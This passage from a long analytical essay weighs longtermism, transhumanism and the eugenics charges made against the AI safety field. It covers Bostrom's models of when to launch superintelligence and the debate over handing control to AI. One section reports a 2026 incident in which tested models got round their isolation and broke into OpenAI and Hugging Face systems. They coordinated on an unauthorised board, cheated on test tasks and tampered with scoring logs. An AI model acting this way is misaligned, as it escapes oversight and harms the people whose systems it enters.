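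In a reply to Alexander's post, MacAskill warned that people who came to care about AI without becoming longtermists might notice how much a safe superintelligence could do for them, judge the risk small by comparison, and want to build it faster. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) had similarly found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who value only their own survival should accept even more risk.

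### Bostrom's case for speed

Bostrom (2026) develops this position in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counting only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, Bostrom calculates that they could expect another 1,400 years. With a probability *x* that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy if

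(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 in all, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Few people who want to slow AI down are asking for it never to exist, so Bostrom's second model, which allows for waiting, matters more. Safety research reduces the risk by the same fraction every year, while people go on dying. The wait that gives the living the most expected years of life is

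*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *n*)],

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which that risk falls, and *m* and *n* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year (*r* is then about 0.105), the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is about nine years. When the formula gives a negative number, the model recommends launching at once.

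These waits are short partly because Bostrom assumes a constant death rate. He sets *m* at one in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year, because the average person has 40 years left. Among 8.2 billion people, that would mean 205 million deaths a year, but his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. Most people die old, so a constant rate moves many of their deaths into the next few years and more than triples the number expected during a short delay. With the actual death rate of about 0.75 per cent, the wait for a starting risk of 20 per cent grows from eight months to 11 years. The right answer lies between the two, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

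Bostrom's later models depend less on the death rate. They separate the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects researchers to learn most about safety in the first weeks or months of that pause, when they can study the real system, and to make slower progress afterwards. The best pause in these models is usually a few months or years. The models also account for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, which lengthens the best wait. Few people, for example, would toss a coin to decide between doubling the years they have left and dying at once. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but he says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy and lists many ways in which a badly designed pause could backfire.

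The first model also leaves out how the benefits are shared. If a launch were certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each, the survivors would have 4,200 years in total. Without the launch, all hundred would have 4,000 years in total, so the launch scores higher in the model. Hardly anyone who cares about living people would agree with that result. Bostrom considers giving extra weight to the worst off, but concludes that this is a reason to launch sooner, because people who are old, sick or poor have the least to lose and the least time to wait.

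He also accepts that waiting as long as 50 years for safer AI might make sense if people could foresee effective treatments for ageing without superintelligence. He thinks such treatments are more plausible if AGI is still decades away, but he does not estimate their probability, so readers cannot tell how much this possibility should change the result.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the support for faster AI development in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and writes about his own chances of reaching 65, so his fear can be explained without concern for future generations. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom concedes that he would not endorse its way of counting, all things considered, but says that it could form part of a more plausible view.

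### War, and a world of machines

Longtermism can also justify terrible losses. Suppose a nuclear war would stop AI, killing five billion people but leaving enough survivors to rebuild. Someone who counts only the living would accept the war only if AI were more than 61 per cent likely to kill everyone, because five billion is 61 per cent of the 8.2 billion people alive. Someone who also counts 10¹⁴ future people would accept it if that risk were just 0.005 per cent.

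Actual proposals, such as Yudkowsky's treaty backed by military strikes, would create a risk of war rather than make it certain. If that risk were one in ten, the expected loss would be 500 million lives, and the treaty would have to cut the risk from AI by about six percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. Anyone who thinks extinction is likely without the treaty could accept it on those terms. But longtermists would accept a much smaller reduction, so there is a wide range of estimates on which they should favour a dangerous policy that everyone else should oppose. Torres's worry about what longtermists might be willing to do is strongest in that range.

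Longtermists have more trouble than their opponents explaining why an AI takeover would be bad. An asteroid that wiped out humanity could leave the future empty, but AI systems that did so might build their own civilisation. If those systems were conscious and happy, a total utilitarian might think little had been lost apart from the people who died. Some effective altruists therefore argue that the usual longtermist case for delaying AI rests on a preference for the human species rather than impartial concern for wellbeing.

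Longtermists can reply that the machines might feel nothing, or might fill the universe with things of no value, but nobody knows how likely this is. Someone who considers only people alive today does not need to know, because the deaths of 8.2 billion people would be a disaster whatever came after them.

### What researchers and effective altruists believe

None of this shows why people actually work on AI safety. Two surveys from 2024 provide some evidence about their motives, though much has changed since.

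*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, carried out for the company AE Studio. Most were under 30, men outnumbered women by about nine to one, and about 55 per cent called themselves politically progressive. They scored high on compassion and low on respect for tradition. Roughly two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. They were also more prone to negative emotion than the general population, and Berg and colleagues suggest this may be part of what draws them to the subject.

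These results fit more than one motive, since a compassionate, anxious person might fear for their family or for people a million years from now. Berg and colleagues also recruited nearly all their respondents through LessWrong, so the survey probably over-represents people close to the rationalist community and is weaker evidence about engineers who came to safety work through an ordinary job.

A parallel survey of about 250 active effective altruists included direct questions about longtermism. About 30 per cent thought the movement's shift towards longtermist causes was good, and about 35 per cent disagreed. Only about a quarter thought these causes should be the movement's main focus, while about 45 per cent thought they should not. The respondents had expected other members to be much keener on these causes.

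The result surprised researchers who had run larger surveys of the movement. They had found a split: the most committed members, including employees of its organisations, gave AI and engineered pandemics higher priority than global poverty. Both findings count against the idea that effective altruists all share one view of the future. That split also suggests that support for longtermist causes is concentrated among the people with most influence over the movement's money and jobs. But a person can put AI first because they expect it to arrive soon, so ranking it highly does not show that they are a longtermist.

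### A dispute about facts

Brennan argues in Asterisk that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts. Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, whatever either of them thinks about future generations. Brennan adds that longtermism by itself could make climate change more urgent. If the one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe that Ord assigns to climate change were the largest threat, longtermists would have to consider grounding the world's aircraft. They don't campaign for this because they think other threats are greater.

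Torres's position supports Brennan's argument. Torres rejects longtermism, but expects a global catastrophe if technology keeps advancing at its present rate and favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky wants much the same policy, though he hopes humanity will one day reach the stars.

Brennan goes too far in suggesting that philosophy hardly matters. Two people who agree that AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone could still disagree about whether to wait ten years for safer AI or risk a war over it. But many critics never reach that question because they doubt that AI is dangerous at all.

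Some of those doubts are now out of date. In *Against jackpot longtermism*, Karpf argued that researchers were nowhere close to AGI and might never build it, and that recent advances were of the "stochastic parrot" kind. That phrase, from the paper on language models that preceded Gebru's departure from Google, describes a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Regardless of how much AI systems understand, they can now pursue a goal for days, work together and break into well-defended computers.

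In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, which it had tried to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around those controls and broke without permission into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI accepts that these actions went against the goals of the tasks it had set, and attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

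The evaluation organisation METR sent two staff to OpenAI to investigate, along with Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI agents, systems that act on their own to complete a task, coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt reports in his own summary that the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs.

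Both organisations belong to the AI safety field, so a sceptic might discount their interpretation. But OpenAI, which had a strong incentive to play the incident down, confirms the break-in. The break-in refutes the claim that AI agents are too limited to plan, cooperate or evade control. It does not show that AI will cause human extinction. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored it. A critic can still argue that killing everyone would be far harder than this, or that companies could prevent such incidents with better security. Experiments and further incidents can test these claims about AI without anyone settling the value of future people.

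People outside the field now warn of extinction too. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits, including the Heat Initiative, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report, quotes their complaint that no other industry may treat products that "could kill us all" as inevitable. The complaint cites recent attacks by AI systems and statements by the companies' own leaders, including Amodei, who in 2025 put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

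The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property. These grounds don't depend on the interests of future generations, so the suit shows that an organisation can demand a halt to AI development without appealing to longtermism. The suit is not evidence that AI will kill anyone, and some of the plaintiffs' fears may have come from the circles that the critics describe, since it quotes company leaders such as Amodei.

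State governments have made related demands. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that eight states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. The states base their case mainly on harm that ChatGPT has allegedly already done to users, including teenagers.

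## Transhumanist aims in the definitions of existential risk and alignment

A person can want to prevent human extinction without caring about posthumans. But many AI safety researchers describe their goal as reducing "existential risk", which Bostrom defined to include some futures in which nobody dies. Torres argues that this definition, combined with the field's idea of alignment, reveals an aim of replacing humanity rather than protecting it.

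### What Bostrom and Ord count as a catastrophe

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Neither phrase mentions human beings, and a superintelligence built by people would also be intelligent life of a kind that originated on Earth. It is therefore unclear whether the definition covers a superintelligence that kills everyone and then founds a flourishing civilisation. Bostrom did list a badly programmed superintelligence as a possible cause of extinction, but his example was a machine that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem, which leaves nothing of value behind.

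Whether an event curtails humanity's potential depends on what that potential is. Bostrom shows what he has in mind when he sorts existential disasters into four classes:

- Bangs: intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- Crunches: human life continues, but humanity can never develop into posthumanity.
- Shrieks: posthumanity arrives, but in a form that achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
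- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises and slowly loses nearly everything we value.

A crunch does not have to kill anyone. Bostrom's examples include a world government that permanently stops technological progress, and "technological arrest", in which becoming posthuman proves too difficult. Under this definition, ten billion people could live in freedom and good health for a million years and still have suffered an existential disaster.

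*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, points out that genocide does not qualify as an existential risk under Bostrom's definition, because it destroys one people rather than all of humanity. Bostrom calls genocide terminal for the people it strikes, and he warns that a disaster humanity can recover from may still be horrific. But the category he considers gravest includes a failure to become posthuman and leaves out genocide.

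Another passage is even harder to separate from transhumanism. Bostrom observes that many people alive now want the chance to become posthuman. He writes that if "desirable" means desirable for them, a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because nearly all of them would die before it came. He does not settle whether "desirable" should be read that way, but few people who did not already hope to become posthuman would have raised the question.

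Bostrom considered crunches much less probable than bangs and advised readers not to let them dominate their thinking unless technological and economic development slowed substantially. Such a slowdown seemed remote in 2002. Since September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies have backed slower development, so someone who follows Bostrom's advice might now have to ask whether a slowdown could become permanent.

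In his 2013 paper, Bostrom described existential risks more broadly, as those that "threaten the entire future of humanity". He also replaced crunches with "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, the point at which its productivity and control over nature are close to their maximum. The description of this class no longer included the word "posthuman", but under his definition, people who chose to stop well short of technological maturity would still suffer a catastrophe.

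In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and his "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agent that people create. He writes that preserving humanity forever as it is now may squander its legacy and give up most of its potential. The "may" matters because Ord also wants humanity to make itself safe and then reflect for a long time before doing anything irreversible. A reader who dislikes transhumanism can accept his definition and understand "potential" as justice, knowledge or art, all of which a permanent dictatorship could destroy. Ord's own idea of that potential, however, includes becoming something other than human.

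The choice of definition changes which futures count as catastrophes:

| Future | Bostrom, 2002 | Human extinction | Permanent loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and creates nothing of value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI kills everyone and founds a flourishing civilisation | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
| People stay as they are for ever, free and healthy | Yes | No | No |
| Everyone chooses to become posthuman, and it goes well | No | Only if posthumans aren't human | No |
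| A kind AI governs contented people for ever | Only if they can never become posthuman | No | Yes |

### Torres's argument about alignment

Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, builds on this definition. The argument, published two weeks after Coxon's resignation, runs as follows:

1. An existential catastrophe is any event that prevents a cosmic utopia of digital posthumans.
2. Aligning a superintelligence means ensuring that it does not cause an existential catastrophe.
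3. An aligned superintelligence is therefore one that brings about the utopia.
4. The utopia is for posthumans rather than our species, so the field's ultimate aims are "broadly pro-extinctionist".

Torres supports this with a history of the field. Early transhumanists noticed that the technologies they were counting on could also kill everyone. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed the simplest remedy, which was to give up whole areas of research. On Torres's account, Bostrom and Yudkowsky rejected this because they believed there could be no utopia without the technologies, and AI safety began as their attempt to make the technologies safe instead.

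Torres limits the conclusion to the field "as traditionally conceived" by existential-risk researchers such as Yudkowsky. It could therefore hold even if many present-day safety researchers don't want to replace anyone.

The conclusion also uses "extinction" in an unusual sense. The word normally means that people die, but a species could also disappear because its members turned themselves into something else. Bostrom suggested that a desirable posthuman world might contain as many as possible of the people now alive, which would mean that they had not died. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) describes the utopia as one in which superintelligence transforms "those who want to be transformed". Anyone who refused might still lose all influence over a world run by posthumans. That is a serious objection to the plan, but it is different from the charge that its supporters want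 humanity to die out.

A larger gap in the argument is that avoiding catastrophe does not require delivering utopia. Bostrom's definition of existential risk concerns the permanent loss of potential. A superintelligence that cured diseases, obeyed its operators and left people free to decide whether to become posthuman would preserve that potential without delivering utopia.

To close this gap, Torres needs evidence that the founders wanted superintelligence to create the utopia itself. Yudkowsky provided some in 2004, when he proposed that a superintelligence should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He imagined a machine that would remake the world without waiting for instructions. But it would produce posthumans only if better-informed people wanted to become posthuman, so even this early idea of alignment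 did not include that result by definition.

### The definitions in use

The best-known public statement of the field's purpose does not depend on Bostrom's definition. The 2023 statement, which MIRI quotes in making its own case, compares "the risk of extinction from AI" to pandemics and nuclear war and does not mention humanity's potential.

Official documents use narrower terms too. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic's first such policy, from 2023, used almost the same figures. A company could satisfy either framework without taking a view on whether people should become posthuman.

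Senior researchers describe the danger in similar ways. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, as saying that developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Paul Christiano, one of the most influential alignment researchers, warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). Someone who wanted humanity to stay exactly as it is could share his fear.

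"Alignment" also usually means something more modest than Torres's second premise implies. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, counts a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity. An AI system that faithfully served a bishop who opposed all human enhancement would meet that definition. A weakness of the definition is that it leaves open whose values the system should follow. A transhumanist company could choose its own, but that choice would not be part of the meaning of "alignment".

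The older meaning of existential risk still appears in some of the field's reference works. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Existential risk* gives human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as examples and quotes Bostrom's 2002 definition. The history of the field defines its subject as risks at least comparable to human extinction "in terms of their moral significance". Someone who thinks losing a posthuman future matters as much as everyone's death could include that loss under this definition.

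In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres observed that writers used "existential risk" more often to mean simply human extinction than in Bostrom's sense. The first premise of the 2026 argument therefore describes Bostrom, who coined the term, better than it describes most people who use it.

### Aguirre's case for keeping the future human

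Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that people should not build superintelligence because of the danger of extinction and loss of control. If AI safety aimed at a posthuman utopia, one would expect its leading figures to regard a world that never builds superintelligence as a failure.

Aguirre defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. He argues that it could improve itself until it far surpassed its makers, that people cannot control something they can neither understand nor predict, and that it would become a "replacement species". He thinks solving alignment, which he defines as making advanced AI reliably do what people want, would not be enough. A few companies could still use aligned AI to take over most of the economy,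 and rival states might go to war to stop one another from getting it.

He therefore wants governments to track the chips that train and run AI, and to set hard limits on how much computation anyone may use. Developers who combine all three properties in one system would be strictly liable for the harm it does. They could still build what he calls "Tool AI", which can be very capable but stays under human control because it does not combine all three. He compares these limits to existing ones on nuclear weapons, human bioengineering and eugenics, a comparison that a transhumanist would be unlikely to make.

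Aguirre does allow that humanity may eventually choose to develop systems more like "wise and powerful benefactors", provided that it knows how to do so safely and decides as a whole. A defender of Torres could say that Aguirre has only postponed the utopia. But Aguirre thinks humanity could reasonably decline it, and nobody who regarded losing the utopia as the catastrophe could accept that.

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, has reached a similar conclusion. He told The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* that companies "need to stop building more powerful AI" and called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium. MIRI also wants a halt, but it is a less clear counterexample because its co-founder Yudkowsky still hopes for a posthuman future and may eventually want the halt to end.

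### What leading figures hope for

Torres's evidence about individuals is stronger than the argument from definitions. Yudkowsky has written of a "glorious transhumanist future". This phrase and his remark about reaching the stars suggest that he fears AI partly because it might destroy a future he wants.

Torres also points to a line in an open letter to Pinker by Alexander, one of the most widely read writers in the rationalist community. Alexander writes that banning smarter-than-human AI forever, instead of solving alignment, would leave humanity in "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". The word "childhood" implies that humanity has not yet grown up, an idea very close to Bostrom's crunch. Alexander's argument against a permanent ban depends partly on this idea, but his argument that AI is dangerous does not.

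Musk went further in October 2026, when he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. The remark alarmed many people who follow AI safety, but Musk runs a company that builds advanced AI, so his remark is better evidence about the AGI race than about safety research.

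Evidence about what someone once read is weaker. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, quotes a New York Times profile in which Amodei enthuses to a friend in 2007 about Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Youthful enthusiasm for Kurzweil does not settle what a person will believe twenty years later, since Torres read the same book at about the same time, embraced the Singularity, worked as a research assistant on the sequel and later rejected the idea.

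### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

In the autumn of 2026 the argument turned to "handover", the idea that people should let trustworthy superintelligent systems run much of the world. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Against Against Handover* distinguishes handover from "successionism", the view that AI should take over even if it kills people or overrides their interests. Alexander calls successionism a compact description of what AI safety is against. He and some others in the field find handover plausible.

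He argues from human interests. Would-be tyrants now need workers and soldiers to obey them, and advanced AI could remove that check, so a few people who controlled AI armies might rule forever. He also regards the state as a service provider and sees no reason to keep people in charge of services that machines would provide better. None of this requires anyone to become posthuman. But in *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes the strongest version he considers, in which people ask a fully aligned, godlike AI to "arrange the world as you see fit". That comes close to Torres's description of an aligned superintelligence.

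Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, found that many people there saw rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes, but few wanted humanity to disappear. One employee of a leading AI company told Teslo that he did not prefer handing control to AI (handover) but could see no other outcome, and that he most feared everyone dying. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's own estimate that a minority of the AI safety community, 30 to 40 per cent, supports handover.

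The quarrel became public on 25 November, when Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were anonymous, but she also cited Amodei's public remarks. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want AI to make the decisions. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research and give orders to people, and sketched a possible economy in which AI systems decide how to distribute resources. He also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions.

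Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of his post, in which he argued that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished AI that governs from AI that drives a car or designs a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. His distinction easily accounts for the remark about safety-critical decisions, but it is harder to apply to AI that distributes an economy's resources, since that is much of what governments do. He had offered that only as one possibility, however, and said that the system could follow human values.

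Commercial rivalry makes the episode harder to interpret. Anthropic had gone public a week earlier, and two of the critics Mills quoted were Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that in June Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had joked that anyone who wanted "a loving ensouled machine God" to watch over humanity should vote for Anthropic. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports Amodei's reply that rivals were using slogans about human control without changing what they built. She also thinks the executives may differ less in practice than their rhetoric suggests, since Altman and Amodei both say they oppose a handover.

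Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the expectation of handover was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles. He works for a competitor, but his explanation doesn't flatter OpenAI either. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website, he imagines a business whose AI systems do almost everything better than people. Human managers would slow it down, so competition would push its owners to step back, and the same pressure would apply throughout the economy. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported that he told an audience at Harvard that people in the industry expect this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. If Ball is right, much of what looks like transhumanist hope is resignation to market forces.

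In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks most AI leaders know the public does not want a handover but have no better plan. The only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, people who fear extinction have to choose between trusting a superintelligence to govern and doing without one, perhaps forever. Someone who cares only about human lives could choose either, depending on the odds. Bostrom's definition gives those who accept it an extra reason to reject a permanent ban, so they could accept a risk of extinction that other people would refuse.

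## The charge of eugenics

Transhumanists hope that beings with greater capacities will one day succeed present humans, and critics see this hope as the old ambition of the eugenicists. Torres called longtermism "eugenics on steroids" in *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, the Truthdig article that opened the series *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (2023). The charge may concern transhumanism's origins, its idea of intelligence, the attitudes of its leading figures, or a plan to produce cleverer children who could make AI safe.

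### What counts as eugenics

Eugenics is the project of improving the inherited qualities of a population. Positive eugenicists try to make desirable traits more common, while negative eugenicists try to stop people they consider unfit from passing on their genes. Both kinds of eugenics are coercive when the state decides who has children and "liberal" when parents decide.

California's sterilisation of some 20,000 people against their will between 1909 and 1979 was negative, coercive eugenics. A couple who screen their embryos for Tay-Sachs, a fatal genetic disease, practise negative liberal eugenics, if "eugenics" is the right word. A couple who pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ practise the positive kind. Some policies fall between coercion and free choice. When someone asked Yudkowsky in 2012 to design a eugenics programme, he suggested taxes or cash bonuses for parents, depending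 on how much their child was likely to cost or benefit society. Torres quotes this but accepts that it was a fictional exercise.

Transhumanists generally reject the label. In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom says that he does not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favours wide parental choice, including for some enhancements. When a reader asked Alexander how embryo selection differs from eugenics, he answered that, unlike the murderous kind, it kills nobody, and that giving a technology a name with bad associations is no argument against it. He is right about the name, but California's eugenics programme sterilised people rather than killing them, so the important difference is consent.

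Gebru and Torres divide the history of eugenics into two waves, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The first began with Galton and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters sought to "improve" people by controlling who had children, which would have taken generations. The second emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it theoretically possible to do this within a single generation. Its supporters say their beliefs have nothing to do with the discriminatory attitudes of the first. Calling it a second wave assumes that the two belong to one movement, which is part of what Gebru and Torres have to show.

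Building an AI system is not eugenics under this definition because it doesn't change anyone's genes. Torres extends the idea by analogy, arguing that the old eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock and longtermists would create a new, posthuman one. The analogy fits people who want superintelligence as a superior successor to humanity, but not a researcher who is trying to stop machines from replacing people.

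### Julian Huxley's two causes

Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. He was also one of the founders of modern evolutionary theory and the first head of UNESCO. In *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, Dunér (2025) describes how Huxley sketched a "new religion for the future" in February 1951 and named it Transhumanism. Huxley used the sketch in a lecture that year and in a 1957 essay. He thought humanity was destined to direct its own evolution.

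Torres compares this with Ord's suggestion in *The Precipice* that reaching humanity's full potential would probably involve "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". Huxley and Ord do express much the same hope. But Torres also reports that Huxley, after watching the rise of Nazism, decided that eugenicists should reject racism. Huxley's career therefore connects transhumanism more firmly with eugenics than with racism.

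How much today's transhumanists owe to Huxley is disputed. Dunér dates the present movement from the mid-1970s and observes that its members rarely discuss him at length. Her working hypothesis is that transhumanism began as Huxley's own vision of the future and later became one that many people shared, which would mean he gave the movement more than its name.

Huxley influenced AI safety only through the transhumanists among the field's founders. His influence helps explain their hopes for posthumans, but explains much less of their fear of machines, which is older than organised transhumanism. Rejecting a finding about AI because Huxley was president of the Eugenics Society would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origins.

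### Intelligence on a single scale

Another charge concerns an idea that AI researchers use every day. It runs as follows:

1. People who talk of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence assume that intelligence is one quantity, of which a being can have more or less.
2. That assumption comes from IQ testing, which eugenicists helped to develop and used to rank people.
3. Anyone who relies on the assumption therefore takes over a eugenic way of ranking minds.

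Torres quotes Gebru's observation that white men designed IQ tests around their own idea of "smartness". In 1972 the psychologist Robert Williams showed how much scores depend on the choice of questions by writing a multiple-choice test on which Black people scored considerably higher than white people.

The second premise is largely true, but the first confuses two kinds of measurement. An IQ score compares a person with other people. Testers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread, at 15. A score of 130 therefore means two standard deviations above average, not 30 per cent more intelligence. The scale cannot be extended far beyond the range of the people it ranks. In the LessWrong discussion of *How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 post about genetic enhancement, one commenter imagined beings with an IQ of 1,000. That score would be 60 standard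 deviations above average, whereas the highest expected among the 8.2 billion people alive is a little over six above it.

Researchers can compare machines with people without such a scale. A system that does at least as well as a person on every task, and better on some, can be called more capable than that person without combining the results into one score. The usual definition of superintelligence comes close to this, because it compares AI with people field by field. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires even less, because it depends mainly on one ability, designing better machines.

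The charge has more force when a system is better at some tasks than others, because somebody then has to decide which tasks matter most. A company that announces AGI because its system is good at programming and mathematics, and leaves out nursing or childcare, makes a value judgment much like those Gebru finds in IQ tests. But the danger does not depend on that judgment. Someone who thinks IQ is meaningless can still worry that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were good at hacking and at working together.

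The charge therefore applies to some claims about AGI and to the social life of the movement around AI safety, but not to most tests of what models can do. Torres quotes Cremer's account of effective altruism, in which members introduce one another as intelligent, surveys sometimes ask for their IQ, and certain leaders have a reputation for intimidating brilliance. Whatever one thinks of intelligence tests, a community like that may defer too readily to its leaders' forecasts, which would be a serious fault in a field that depends on forecasts.

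### Bostrom's email and his apology

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student in London, posted in a thread about offensive styles of communication on the Extropians' mailing list. He wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, said he thought the sentence was true, and used a racial slur to show how he expected most people to hear it. Torres came across the email in 2022 and asked Bostrom's long-time collaborator Anders Sandberg whether it was authentic. Bostrom published an apology on 9 January 2023.

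Bostrom called the email disgusting, said it did not represent his views "then or now", and said he had first apologised for it within 24 hours of writing it. He blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and healthcare for some differences in cognitive capacity. He wrote that the question of whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was not his area of expertise and that he would leave it to others.

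Critics objected mainly to this last part. Torres argues that Bostrom apologised for the slur without withdrawing the factual claim, and that no evidence supports a genetic explanation. Some effective altruists were almost as harsh. titotal (2023) wrote in *Does EA understand how to apologize for things?* that people on all sides had condemned the email, and ranked the apology among the worst they had ever seen. Oxford University investigated and told Bostrom in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. That finding about his character doesn't repair the apology, in which he left a claim open when he could have said that the evidence did not support it.

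### "Dysgenic" pressures and Charles Murray

The passage that matters most for AI safety is in Bostrom's published 2002 paper on existential risks. He listed "dysgenic" pressures, the opposite of eugenic ones, among the possible causes of a crunch, in which humanity survives but never becomes posthuman. He suggested that an advanced society may need enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places such people were having fewer children. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* notes that critics have called this concern eugenicist.

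Torres quotes the worry but not what follows it. Bostrom then all but dismissed the danger, saying that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century, that genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes linked to intellectual ability, and that natural evolution was too slow to matter before other developments made the issue moot. Even so, he had included a fall in average intelligence in a list of possible disasters for the species, and mentioned that genetic selection by parents might counter it.

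The passage does not mention race. Torres finds a racial meaning in the words "in some places", because white people had lower fertility than other groups at the time, and cites as support a chapter Bostrom and Sandberg wrote in 2017. In it, they repeated the claim about intelligence and fertility and cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which reported that non-white Americans had more children and lower test scores. Bostrom and Sandberg may not have accepted everything in the papers they cited, but they chose old and racially loaded evidence for a claim about modern societies.

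Other evidence concerns Charles Murray, who wrote *The Bell Curve* (1994) with Richard Herrnstein. The book linked differences in average IQ between racial groups to genes, a theory that Mother Jones (2026) calls "thoroughly debunked". Torres reports the following connections:

- Alexander wrote in a leaked email that "human biodiversity", the view that groups differ in traits such as intelligence for genetic reasons, was "probably partially correct". He has also aligned himself with Murray in public.
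- Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu took statistics linking IQ to poverty and crime from *The Bell Curve*.
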